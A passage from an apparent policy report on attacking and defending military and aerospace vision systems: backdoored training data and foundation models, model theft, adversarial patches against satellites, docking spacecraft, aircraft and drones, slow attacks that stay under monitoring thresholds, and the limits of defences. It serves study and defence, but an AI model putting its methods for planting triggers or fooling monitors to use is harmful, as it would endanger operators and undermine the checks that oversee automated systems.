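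| Blended image | 93.8% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 97.6% |

Dräger and colleagues counted any wrong label on a triggered picture as a success, so ordinary mistakes inflate their figures. The model trained on the small set with the white square as the trigger mislabelled 16 per cent of clean pictures, so ordinary mistakes must account for part of its 45 per cent success rate. It had also lost 12 percentage points of ordinary accuracy, which a careful buyer would notice.

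The square probably did so much better on the large set because that set had about 50 poisoned pictures per category, compared with about 15 in the small set. The attack relabelled each category as the next one on the list, so the model had to learn a separate false rule for every category.

An outsider could hardly replace 30 per cent of a military training set, but poisoning can work with much smaller shares. Reese and colleagues cite rates as low as 0.005 per cent in other settings. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that the absolute number of poisoned samples matters more than the share, since 250 documents were enough to backdoor language models of very different sizes. That finding comes from text, but if it also held for images, adding clean data would offer little protection.

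The blended trigger is less useful to an army than its scores suggest. It changes the whole picture, so nobody could paint it on a vehicle. The attacker would have to alter image files both during training and when the system is in use, and someone with that access could erase the launcher from the picture instead. The white square scores worse, but an attacker could paint it on a real vehicle.

Some satellites also record bands of light outside the visible range, which gives an attacker more places to hide a trigger. An analyst looking at a normal colour picture would not see a trigger placed only in an infrared band. Islam, Wu and colleagues (2024) put triggers in only some of the bands in *Sub-Band Backdoor Attack in Remote Sensing Imagery*, and none of the eight defences they tried stopped the attack. All eight had already performed poorly against the simpler BadNets version.

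Most of this research concerns classifiers. In *OOBA*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attack detectors for overhead images by moving the bounding boxes in the training data to include more background, or by changing the labels. The extra background helps the detector learn the backdoor on very small objects. An analyst might not care about a slightly misplaced box, but at 3 centimetres per pixel, an error of 100 pixels moves a drone's aim point by 3 metres.

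Average success rates can also mislead an attacker. An army that wants to hide one kind of launcher needs to know the success rate for that launcher. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) argues that studies of targeted poisoning usually average over randomly chosen pictures, which hides how much harder some are to attack than others. Brewer and colleagues found a similar spread between classes, with success rates from 0 to 100 per cent.

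### Tampered foundation models

A foundation model is a large network pretrained on very broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. If an attacker plants a backdoor in one, every detector built on it may inherit the backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe a laboratory attack, BadEncoder, whose backdoor carried over from a pretrained image network to several later tasks. Inspecting the model on arrival may not be enough, since *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) presents a backdoor that the buyer's own fine-tuning activates.

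When a backdoor attack rarely succeeds on a large model, the reason may be only that nobody has yet adapted the attack to that model. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025) found that the classic methods were almost ineffective on models that outline objects in video, then presented a new attack designed for these models.

No published study seems to have planted a backdoor in a foundation model made for overhead images. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from Fu and colleagues, whose altered pictures, computed on public CLIP models, also misled GeoChat, the overhead-imagery model described earlier. Specialised models can therefore share weaknesses with public ones, but no one has tested whether they would also inherit a backdoor.

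### What TrojAI found

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find backdoors, which it calls trojans, in finished models. Government testers and their partners built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Competing research teams wrote software to identify the models with backdoors, and the testers ran it on models the teams had never seen. The software had to work without information about how each model was trained, which many real buyers also lack.

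The testers made some of the backdoors very selective. In one example, a coloured shape on a zebra removed the detection box around that zebra but not the boxes around the rest of the herd. Other triggers worked only in a certain colour or position. To train the models to respond this way, the testers added triggers in the wrong colour or position to training pictures and kept the correct labels. In another example, the trigger lay on a roundabout, where it could be mistaken for public art.

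The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, usually by comparing them with those of models known to be clean or backdoored. It is fast but works less well on larger models. Trigger inversion searches for a small pattern that makes the model fail on many pictures, much as an attacker computes an adversarial patch. If a small pattern has a very large effect, the software flags the model.

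A team from Purdue University used trigger inversion to score 0.96 and 0.93 in the two rounds with object detectors. The score is the chance that the software ranks a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Software that catches 90 per cent of backdoored models while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of clean ones would score roughly 0.96. Nine in ten of its alarms would be correct if half the models had backdoors, but only about one in twelve would be if one model in a hundred had one.

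Real buyers would probably do worse. In each object detector round, the teams could tune their software on more than 120 example models, while the buyer of a single military detector may have none. Reese and colleagues found that the software worked well across different architectures but was extremely sensitive to other changes, such as the type of trigger and the training settings. Some teams later adapted their methods to work with few or no backdoored examples.

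False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because clean models have accidental weaknesses that behave like backdoors. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans. For example, a model that has always seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise cows. A buyer should still want to know about these weaknesses, because an enemy who finds one can exploit it without tampering with anything.

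Repairing a model can weaken a backdoor that the buyer has detected, but TrojAI found no way to be certain that a repaired model was clean. For a critical system, it is safer to retrain from data and weights the buyer trusts, if there are any.

### Stealing a model

Model extraction means copying a model by querying it. *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (2025), on satellite monitoring of arms control, lists it as one of four threats to study, along with data poisoning, evasion and inferring a model's training data.

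The toy model in the first section, which adds up 10,000 weighted pixels, is easy to steal. If the attacker sends an image that is black except for one white pixel, the score that comes back is that pixel's weight. After 10,000 such images, the attacker has the whole model. Showing only a confidence rounded to two decimal places would make this harder, because one pixel changes the confidence by 0.0025, so it would still read 0.50.

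Large networks are harder to copy. The attacker sends the network many images, records the boxes and confidence scores it returns, and trains another network to produce the same outputs. The copy's weights differ from the original's, but it tends to make similar mistakes. Extraction therefore gives a black-box attacker a better stand-in for the original, but not true white-box access. An enemy can rarely query a military system, so it might use a front company to subscribe to a commercial detection service and hope that the military version is similar.

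Stealing the weights gives an attacker the exact model. A detector with 25 million weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 50 megabytes, so an employee could carry it out on a memory stick. An enemy can also recover the weights from a crashed drone. Encryption makes that harder, but the drone has to decrypt the weights to use them, so the key or the means of getting it is usually on board too. The security of the weights then depends largely on how well the maker has protected the processor.

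Stealing a model's weights gives an attacker white-box access instead of black-box access. RAND's experiment suggested that this makes an attack only modestly stronger, but it also removes much of the guesswork. The attacker can test thousands of designs on a computer without alerting anyone and paint only the best one. The attacker can also search for natural trojans at leisure.

A stolen model goes out of date when its owner retrains the original. But the new version probably keeps many of the old weaknesses if the developers started from the same weights and added only a few new images.

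### Retraining on images the enemy controls

When an army retrains its detectors to keep up with new paint and decoys, some of the training images show scenes that its enemy has arranged. This is one of the points of attack on Bastian's map. The enemy usually controls only what is in the picture, not the label, but it can fool the people who write the labels. If they mistake a good dummy for a launcher, the model learns to treat the dummy's features as a launcher's. Doctored photographs posted online could have the same effect if developers collect training pictures from social media.

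A subtler method works even when every label is correct. Suppose an army paints a white cross on all its dummy launchers, and the other side's analysts correctly label them as decoys. A model retrained on those pictures may learn that a cross means a decoy. The army then paints crosses on its real launchers so that the model will classify them as decoys too. Reese and colleagues describe laboratory attacks that also rely on correct labels, in which no single training picture looks suspicious.

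The army must guess that its opponent collects pictures of the dummies and uses a separate label for decoys, and it cannot see whether the retrained model has learned the rule. The trick also does not last long, because analysts can correct the model once they identify a few real launchers with crosses.

Automatic labelling would make the problem worse. Suppose a detector finds 600 of 1,000 newly painted trucks, and the update software treats everything outside the detector's boxes as background. The other 400 trucks then enter the training set as examples of empty road, and the next version may miss even more. People can catch such errors, but units that retrain a model within hours have little time to check the labels.

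### Known incidents

Almost all the evidence for backdoors comes from laboratories. Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers have not appeared outside the laboratory. Researchers who applied TrojAI's methods to models in public libraries found no coordinated attacks. The methods work less well on very large models, so they could have missed some attacks.

Attackers have used cruder methods on civilian AI. Some models on Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, contained code that could attack the computer of anyone who loaded them. The security company Wiz found flaws in Hugging Face and in SAP's AI service that exposed customers' private models. An intern at ByteDance allegedly sabotaged the training of a model. US prosecutors charged a Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets to start a company in China.

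No case of a poisoned or backdoored vision model in military service is publicly known. Secrecy may be one reason. Another is that when a model misses a launcher, the operator sees the same failure whether the cause was a backdoor, new paint or too few training images.

Theft is closer to reality. Russians have recovered a downed Hornet, as described earlier, although nothing public shows that they extracted its weights.

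## Attacks on vision used to fly spacecraft and aircraft

When a detector on the ground misses a truck, an analyst may still find it the next day, but on a spacecraft or aircraft, a vision model's output often goes straight to software that deletes an image or moves the vehicle. Software that moves the vehicle runs a control loop in which it estimates a position, corrects the course and takes another picture, often many times a second. An error in one estimate moves the vehicle to the wrong place, and the camera takes the next picture from there.

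A satellite also has little capacity to run a second model that checks the first. *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity* (2023) notes that machine learning in orbit must run within strict limits on power, memory and computing. Updates are rarer than on the ground because nobody can reach the hardware if one goes wrong. An attacker can also use the update route to break in. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft* (2024) simulated an intruder who broke into the ground systems, altered a navigation model and loaded it back onto the spacecraft.

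### Discarding clear images

Clouds cover about two thirds of the Earth at any moment, so a satellite that downloads every picture wastes much of its radio time. PhiSat-1, a small European Space Agency satellite, carries a model called CloudScout that uses three bands of light, two blue and one near-infrared, to label each scene cloudy or not cloudy. The satellite transmits only the clear scenes. If an attacker makes a clear scene look cloudy to the model, the satellite does not transmit the picture.

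*Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector* (Du, Law and colleagues, 2021) describes a paint pattern computed to fool a copy of CloudScout, which the team built from the detector's published description. They measured how 80 exterior paints reflect light and used software to choose a mixture for each cell of the pattern. They then pasted the pattern, 100 pixels square, into 400 clear scenes of 512 by 512 pixels.

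| Pattern | Clear scenes still labelled clear |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any mixture of the paints | 12% |
| Colours close to single paints | 19% |
| The same, camouflaged to look like hills | 28% |
| The same, camouflaged to look like desert | 37% |
| Four smaller patterns, close together | 62% |
| Four smaller patterns, spread out | 87% |

The large pattern covers less than 4 per cent of the scene, but the team had trained the model to call a scene cloudy only if cloud covered more than 70 per cent. The model was therefore reacting to the pattern's design rather than to the amount of cloud-like surface. The four smaller patterns have the same total area but work much less well, so an attacker needs one large, unbroken site.

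A model that used all 13 of the satellite's bands still labelled 96 per cent of the scenes correctly against a new pattern computed to attack it. Doubling the size of the three-band model helped far less, and that model labelled only 25 to 38 per cent correctly. Extra bands seem to be a good defence, but they need more computing power, which small satellites lack.

At 20 metres per pixel, the pattern would be 2 kilometres on each side. Du and colleagues point out that some airports and solar farms are larger. They ran their tests only on a computer. If a litre of paint covers 10 square metres, one coat would take 400,000 litres. A state could afford that, but any satellite with different software could still photograph the site.

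The owner of the cloud-screening satellite would have trouble noticing the attack, because one rejected picture is unremarkable. If each pass independently had a two-thirds chance of cloud, ten rejections in a row would happen by chance only 1.7 per cent of the time. But real cloud lingers, so even ten in a row might not raise suspicion outside a desert. Comparing the rejections with weather satellite data would expose the attack sooner.

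### Judging the position of another spacecraft

A spacecraft that docks with, refuels or inspects another needs to know the target's pose (its relative position and orientation). *Pose Estimation for Non-Cooperative Spacecraft Rendezvous Using Neural Networks* (Sharma and D'Amico, 2019) describes a network that estimates pose from a single greyscale image. If the estimate is wrong, the approaching spacecraft (the chaser) could miss the target or hit it.

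Wang, Aouf and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation*, simulated a chaser spacecraft closing on its target from 60 metres to 10 metres. Before the attack, their network's average error was about half a metre in position and 0.7 degrees in orientation. They then altered the pixels of several consecutive frames, using the same method as the toy model in the first section. They counted the attack as a success if the chaser missed its stopping point.

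They conclude that attacking at least 15 consecutive frames, once the chaser is within 30 metres, usually makes it miss. In their tables, the chaser missed in 19 of 30 such combinations of strength, distance and duration, but stronger attacks did not always work better. Shifting pixels by 5, 30 or 50 per cent of the brightness range worked in all six combinations of distance and duration, while 10 per cent worked in only one and 1 per cent in none.

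The simulation probably exaggerates the danger. As published, its equations set the chaser's position to the network's estimate, minus a step of up to one metre. A five-metre error in the estimate therefore moves the spacecraft five metres at once, which real thrusters could not do. The guidance scheme also does not check the estimates against the chaser's earlier motion.

This attack also requires control of the camera feed, and an intruder with that much access might be able to fire the thrusters directly. Placing a pattern on the target would not require breaking into the system, but nobody seems to have published a test of such a pattern, even on a mock-up.

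Very few people could put a pattern on the target. Its owner, its builder or a supplier of its panels or insulating foil could do so before launch. After launch, only another spacecraft that came close enough to touch the target could add one. The most realistic attacker is therefore a state that expects a foreign satellite to inspect one of its own satellites. For a company servicing a customer's satellite, the risk comes mainly from the supply chain.

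The target's owner would probably have to work without the chaser's network. According to *NeRF-based Visualization of 3D Cues Supporting Data-Driven Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2025), developers usually train these networks on images generated from a computer model of the target. The owner has the most accurate drawings, so it can train a good stand-in. It could also skip the computation and launch a satellite that doesn't match the drawings it has released, with a false panel or a different foil.

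A backdoor would give the attacker more control than a pattern. *6DAttack* (2025) poisoned pose-estimation networks for everyday objects so that the estimate shifted by a chosen amount whenever a particular trigger object appeared. Nobody has shown this with spacecraft, but a bracket on the target could serve as the trigger, and the attacker could choose an offset that leads to a collision.

Wang and colleagues also trained a second network to detect their attack by looking for changes in which internal features drove the pose estimate. It correctly classified 99 per cent of simulated frames and 96 per cent of laboratory pictures of a one-ninth scale model. If it misclassified unattacked frames at the laboratory error rate, an approach of 2,500 frames would produce more than 90 false alarms, too many for the chaser to abort at each one.

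### Runways and taxiways

Airliners can already land automatically, but *LARD* (2023), which presents a set of runway images, says the current systems are costly to install and maintain and reduce the number of landings an airport can handle. A vision-based system would find the runway's corners in a camera image and use them to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation. An error in either could put the aircraft beside the runway or short of it. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) lists resistance to adversarial attack among three significant unsolved problems. No published attack on runway detection appears to have involved an aircraft in flight.

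More evidence exists for taxiing, all of it from simulators. Boeing's experimental TaxiNet uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) found that small image disturbances could steer a simulated aircraft off the runway, and that it was most vulnerable at the gaps between the centreline's dashes. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) found a failure caused by an ordinary runway marking.

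### Drones that follow, avoid and navigate

Researchers have tested attacks on drones in flight. A drone that follows a person usually keeps its distance by keeping the box around that person the same size in the camera image. *FlyTrap* exploits this with a printed umbrella. The tracker locks onto a small part of the pattern, which shrinks the box, and the drone flies closer to restore the box to its original size. If the box is half as tall as it should be, the drone halves its distance.

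| Drone | Starting distance | Result of ten flights |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Came within 9 m six times and 6 m three times, no crashes |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Six crashes |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Eight crashes |

The researchers had no access to these drones' software, so this is some of the best evidence of a physical attack on any vision system in flight. But only one of their umbrellas worked, and its pattern resembled a standing person. In computer tests against the tracker it was designed to fool, that umbrella scored 42 per cent, while one bearing a photograph of the person scored 46. The main flight results do not include the photograph umbrella, which might have fooled the drones just as well. The researchers also report 100 per cent success against trackers whose workings they knew fully, but in those trials someone carried the drone by hand.

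The attack threatens surveillance drones more than attack drones, which are supposed to reach their targets. Steering an attack drone off course could do more to help the crew of a targeted truck. *Banshee* (2026) used sound to disturb the stabilising mount of a drone's camera, which made the tracker switch to another target in 79 per cent of trials on average. Some of the trials were in flight.

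DroNet, a network for collision avoidance, takes an image and returns a steering angle and a probability of collision. Tian and colleagues altered single images to make both outputs as wrong as possible. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) objects that this attack might even improve the drone's flying, because the attacker cannot choose the direction of the error.

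A drone without satellite positioning can estimate its movement by comparing successive frames, a method called visual odometry. It can also match its pictures to a stored aerial map, as Kinnari, Verdoja and Kyrki (2021) explain in *GNSS-denied geolocalization of UAVs by visual matching of onboard camera images*. Errors in visual odometry add up, so if a drone overestimates its movement by 5 per cent, its estimated position is off by about 10 kilometres after a 200-kilometre flight. The *Kidnapping* paper reports that Nemcovsky and colleagues placed patches at fixed positions and badly distorted the distance estimated by visual odometry, in simulation and in real experiments.

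An enemy would need such patches along much of a long route, and a successful map match would correct the accumulated error. Drones that use a downward camera to hover are easier to disturb. *SoK* (2019), a survey of drone security, describes how researchers hijacked one by aiming a laser and a projector at the surface below it.

### Rejecting impossible readings

A filter predicts the next position from the vehicle's recent motion and compares it with the camera's estimate. If an airliner approaches at 70 metres a second and its camera gives ten positions a second, each position should be about 7 metres beyond the last. A filter that accepts differences of up to 3 metres would ignore a sudden jump of 50 metres and rely on its prediction until the camera's estimates were back within that limit. An attacker therefore has to sustain an error that remains plausible from frame to frame.

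Because a runway's shape is fixed, software can check a vision network's output using a single frame. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes software that calculates the aircraft pose that best fits the runway corners the network has found, then compares those corners with where they should appear from that pose. In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No pose fits both that end and the correct near end, so the software raises an alarm.

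This check has little information to spare. Four corners provide eight numbers, two for each corner, and a pose consists of six. If one corner is wrong, the other three still provide the six numbers needed, but if two are wrong, only four good numbers remain. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, therefore monitor for only one faulty corner at a time. In general:

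largest number of faulty points the check can monitor = number of points − 3

With six points, which could include some threshold markings, the check could monitor for three faults. Bruvik and colleagues also calculate a protection level, a limit that the pose error should exceed only with a stated, very small probability, even if the check has missed a fault. When the protection level is larger than the error the aircraft can safely tolerate, the aircraft stops relying on the camera and uses other instruments. The calculation assumes that each corner fails independently with the same probability. This is doubtful even for accidents such as glare, and an attacker would try to move all the corners together.

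Aircraft and spacecraft can also check their cameras against independent instruments. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) lists comparing the camera with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, as a medium-cost defence. This comparison should work well against the *FlyTrap* umbrella, because a printed pattern does not change how long a laser pulse takes to return. It would also help a docking spacecraft, although a single distance reading does not measure the target's orientation.

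Checks can also help an attacker who only wants to stop the mission. An airliner can respond to an alarm by abandoning the approach and trying again, and a chaser spacecraft can back away. But if an inspection satellite retreats at every alarm, an attacker who keeps triggering alarms can prevent it from getting its pictures.

### Slow and consistent deception

A false runway painted 50 metres to one side of the real one, with the same dimensions, would pass the geometric check because all four corners would be wrong by a consistent amount and would fit a possible pose perfectly. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect errors of this kind.

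Filters can miss errors that grow slowly. If the filter in the airliner example accepts each camera position and bases its next prediction on it, an attack could increase the error by 10 centimetres with every reading and stay well within the 3-metre limit. After a minute the position would be 60 metres out, although the aircraft's other instruments would probably reveal the error long before then.

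Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023), in *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, tested how much motion sensors and satellite positioning help to reveal attacks on a drone's camera. They simulated a drone that followed a vehicle or landed on it, with detectors set to a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. When they falsified only the camera images, a standard statistical detector caught 65 to 79 per cent of the attacks by the time the drone was 0.4 metres off course. When they also falsified the motion and satellite positioning data, the alarm rate stayed at about 1 per cent. The drone strayed up to 3 metres while following and 1 metre while landing before the vehicle left the camera's view.

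The combined attack works because the false data are consistent with the drone's physics. It starts with a tiny error in the reported tilt, which the drone does not correct. A tilt of half a degree pushes a hovering drone nearly 3 metres sideways in 8 seconds, and the attacker subtracts that movement from every reading. A larger initial error acts faster but is easier to detect. In the landing test, an error ten times larger raised the detection rate from 1 per cent to between 55 and 79 per cent.

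The attacker needs access to the network that carries the drone's sensor data and a good model of how the drone flies. Falsifying a motion sensor from outside is difficult, but satellite positioning is much easier to falsify. *MIXED-SENSE* (2024) emulated a rogue drone that rebroadcast satellite signals to lead another drone off course while keeping the error below the alarm threshold. Many military drones navigate by camera because an enemy is jamming or faking satellite signals, so they cannot rely on those signals to check the camera.

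A printed pattern can also evade checks for consistency over time. *FlyTrap* tested its umbrella, on recorded video and with full knowledge of the tracker, against software that checks whether a box moves and changes shape as a pedestrian's would. The software raised an alarm for 61 per cent of the original patterns but only 3 per cent of patterns designed to evade it. A second check, which also looked at the person's posture, flagged 52 per cent of the evasive patterns, but it also flagged ordinary umbrellas 66 per cent of the time. An operator would probably turn it off in wet weather.

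## Defences and what they cost

The checks on camera-guided aircraft rely on known facts, such as the shape of a runway or how far a drone can move in a tenth of a second. Few such facts are available for checking a detector that searches for trucks. Its owner can instead make the network harder to fool, clean the image first, compare several sensors or have a person check the image. Each of these reduces accuracy, takes time or costs money. Scanning networks for backdoors and digitally signing image files protect against tampering, but not against a pattern painted on a roof.

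### Training on attacks

Adversarial training adds a search to ordinary training. For each batch of images, an inner step looks for the allowed change that raises the detector's error most, just as an attacker would. An outer step then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed images. The software is looking for the weights that minimise:

average over all training images of (the largest error that an allowed change can cause)

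In the toy model from the first section, suppose one group of pixels is 0.2 brighter on average when a truck is present, and another group is only 0.005 brighter. Ordinary training uses both cues. An attacker who can move every pixel by 0.01 can reverse the second cue, so the outer step pushes the weights on that cue towards zero. Adversarial training usually somewhat reduces accuracy on unaltered images because the second cue was useful there.

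Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied the method in *PBCAT* to detectors trained on about 118,000 everyday photographs. Because trying every patch position in the inner step would take too long, their software places a square at random on each object, cuts it into 64 pieces and alters only the half that most affect the detector's error. It also adds faint noise to the whole picture. They measured average precision (mAP for a single class) on pictures of people with patches that an attacker had computed with full knowledge of each detector.

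| Detector | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37% | 78% |
| FCOS | 54% | 58% |
| DN-DETR | 2% | 56% |

On people without patches, Faster R-CNN's score fell only from 96.2 to 95.4 per cent. That is a small loss, given that *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that every earlier scheme it reviewed had reduced accuracy. However, FCOS gained only four points, so a benefit measured on one detector may not carry over to another. Doubling the width of the training patches lowered the score under attack from 78 to 63 per cent, perhaps because a big patch destroys too much of the object for the network to learn from.

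These results come from photographs of people taken from the ground. Adversarial training is harder for overhead detectors, partly because labelled images are scarce. *ARMOR* worked mainly with Du and colleagues' few hundred pictures of a side street, and found that adversarial training was unstable and performed poorly in every setting. Its method leaves out the inner search. It blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes so that the network has to learn from the cars. It also pastes random colours on each car so that the network gets used to patches. A final round of training mixes in ordinary pictures, because a network trained only on black backgrounds reports many cars that aren't there.

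The table gives the average object score for cars in digital tests, where the usual threshold is 0.50.

| Training | No patch | Patch made for the original model | Patch made for this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary retraining on the street | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| The same, with random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

With printed patches on car roofs, ARMOR scored 0.75, compared with 0.38 after ordinary retraining. Its loss of 0.04 on clean pictures hardly matters, but on motion-blurred pictures of unpatched cars it scored only 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the ordinary model. This is a serious drawback for a detector on a moving drone.

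The protection also has limits. When the team varied the attack, the strongest version lowered the average score to 0.48, just under the threshold. The street pictures all came from one fixed camera, although the method also worked on drone footage of a car park. Losing the background might impair satellite detectors more, because a truck that covers 29 by 8 pixels provides little other information.

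### Finding the patch

Software can also search for the patch itself. In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Van Etten pasted ten published patches onto satellite images and trained a detector to find them. On 1,029 test images, the detector reached an F1 score of 0.999. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. The detector had trained on the same ten patches, which makes the result less impressive.

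His fuller study, *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, tested 24 patches on drone images of cars, vans, trucks and buses. A vehicle detector scored 0.55 without patches and 0.38 with them. A patch detector, trained on ten of the patches, averaged 0.68 over all 24, so the patches were easier to detect than the unpatched vehicles. It averaged 0.75 on the ten training patches and 0.64 on the other 14, which shows that it generalised fairly well to new patches.

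The patch detector almost missed two black-and-white patches, which scored 0.13 and 0.12, and one of them also hid vehicles better than any other patch in the study. Van Etten suspects that their lack of colour made them too different from the training set. This cannot be the whole explanation, because two of the ten training patches have "gray" in their names, and the detector easily found several other grey patches. An attacker who can test designs against a patch detector would look for such exceptions.

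Patch detectors also raise false alarms. In *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2022), a defence trained on low-resolution images still found the patch in a high-resolution one, but also marked many areas that had no patch. An enemy could add to the confusion by laying cheap patches on empty ground. Even so, an analyst may only need an alert that a strange pattern is present.

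A drone steering itself needs more than an alert, so some defences blank out or smooth the suspected patch and then run the detector. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on pictures of people. Without a defence, the average precision under attack was 31 per cent. The three best defences raised it to 76 or 77 per cent. One of them, PAD, took about 30 seconds per image, so one second of drone video at 30 frames a second would take about 15 minutes. Another, NutNet, took 71 milliseconds per image, which is about 14 images a second.

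Natural-looking patches, such as one resembling a dog, were harder to remove. NutNet raised precision by only 7 to 10 points against two kinds of them, compared with more than 30 against the usual garish ones. But natural-looking patches did much less damage even without the defence, leaving precision above 70 per cent.

PAD did worse on overhead images. In ARMOR's tests, cars had an average score of 0.48 with PAD in place when the patch was made without knowledge of the defence. ARMOR suggests this is because clutter such as construction sites makes a smooth patch look normal from above.

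### An attacker who knows the defence

A defence can defeat a standard attack program without making the detector any safer. Suppose the owner of the toy model rounds every pixel's brightness to the nearest 0.1 before adding up the score. The attack program changes each pixel's brightness very slightly to measure how the score responds. The rounding removes nearly all of these changes, so the program finds nothing to exploit and the defence appears to work.

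An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the changes and shift all 10,000 pixels by 0.01, as before. If brightness is evenly spread, about one pixel in ten crosses a rounding boundary and jumps by 0.1. The score then falls by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0, the same as without the defence.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) shows how common the problem was. Its researchers studied how thirteen published defences worked and designed attacks that got round them. The results for patch defences look similar. Zheng and colleagues' main tests used patches designed without taking the defence into account, while Li and colleagues used patches designed to beat it. Both groups tested several of the same defences on Faster R-CNN, with these results for average precision in detecting people.

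| Defence | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacker targets the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 37% |
| LGS (smooths busy areas) | 81% | 24% |
| NAPGuard (finds patches) | 86% | 47% |
| SAC (outlines and removes patches) | 66% | 57% |
| Jedi (removes areas of high disorder) | 68% | 64% |

The two studies used different patches and training, so the columns are only roughly comparable, but the ranking of the defences changes completely between them. The two that rank highest in the left column rank lowest in the right, and the detector performs worse with LGS than with no defence.

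Zheng and colleagues also ran some attacks that targeted the defences, and PAD resisted them well. They attribute this to its complexity, which makes it hard for an attacker to calculate how to change the patch. This is weak reassurance because the rounding defence also looked strong until someone found a way around the calculation.

### DARPA's GARD programme

When DARPA (2019) announced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme, it said that existing defences protected only against specific attacks chosen in advance. GARD aimed to develop defences against broad categories of attack, and theory to explain where the weaknesses in AI systems come from.

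The most visible results of DARPA's GARD programme are tools for testing. The *GARD* page lists Armory, a testbed that runs defences through attack scenarios, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences for developers. It also lists APRICOT, a set of about 1,000 photographs of printed patches, and sample defences from Google for self-study. According to DARPA (2021), researchers can alter Armory's scenarios to check whether a defence gives repeatable results across a range of attacks.

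Bruce Draper, who managed the programme, said in a podcast interview, the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 6*, that a more robust system always loses a little accuracy and that he did not expect any defence to last forever. He also said that practice had got ahead of theory. Engineers can relate the length of an encryption key to the security it provides, but nobody can yet make a similar statement about a detector.

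According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), GARD passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office as the programme wound down. A DARPA official called the defences state of the art but gave no figures for how well they worked. The tests were also not always realistic. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) notes that GARD's seventh evaluation pasted patches digitally onto simulated street scenes. When the researchers built the patches into the simulated scene, the weather and nearby objects changed how the patches looked.

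GARD's lasting contribution is therefore probably a way for buyers to test a defence properly, by attacking it, before buying it. That is useful, but it falls well short of the guarantee of robustness in the programme's name.

### Guarantees against small patches

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no patch within stated limits can change a particular result. ObjectSeeker, one of two certified defences that Zheng and colleagues tested, draws lines across the image, blacks out everything on one side of each line and runs the detector on every resulting version. If the patch is small, at least one version hides all of it and still shows part of the object. If the detector can recognise the object from that part, the patch's design makes no difference.

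The proof therefore depends on how much of the object remains. Suppose a patch 1.2 metres wide sits in the middle of the 9-metre truck from the first section. In the drone image, blacking out the patch and the rear of the truck leaves the front 130 pixels, which may well be enough. In the satellite image, it leaves about 12 pixels. If a patch covers the whole roof, nothing remains and no guarantee applies.

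On YOLOv3, ObjectSeeker raised average precision from 32 to 69 per cent against one patch and from 30 to 69 per cent against two. NutNet reached 87 and 84 per cent but offers no guarantee. ObjectSeeker's certified guarantee therefore came with average precision 15 to 18 points lower than NutNet's. The share of objects for which a proof holds can be much lower than these measured scores.

The user must also set the maximum number and size of patches in advance. According to Zheng and colleagues, the computation required rises exponentially with the number of patches, because the software must check every combination of positions. An enemy painting a truck may exceed either limit. Certified defences suit detectors that look at large, well-resolved objects and have time to spare, but few military detectors work under those conditions.

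### Spare models and scrambled pixels

RAND tested two ways to keep an attacker's information out of date, both on the small ten-class network described earlier. In the first, the owner splits the training data, trains a separate model on each part and deploys one of them. If an enemy steals that model, the owner switches to one of the others.

Zhang and colleagues found that splitting the training data among several models, to have spares if one is stolen, usually does more harm than good. A model trained on all the data was right on 18 per cent of pictures altered by an attacker who knew nothing about the model. Three models each trained on a third of the data were right on 10 to 12 per cent. RAND would therefore keep spares only where theft is very likely.

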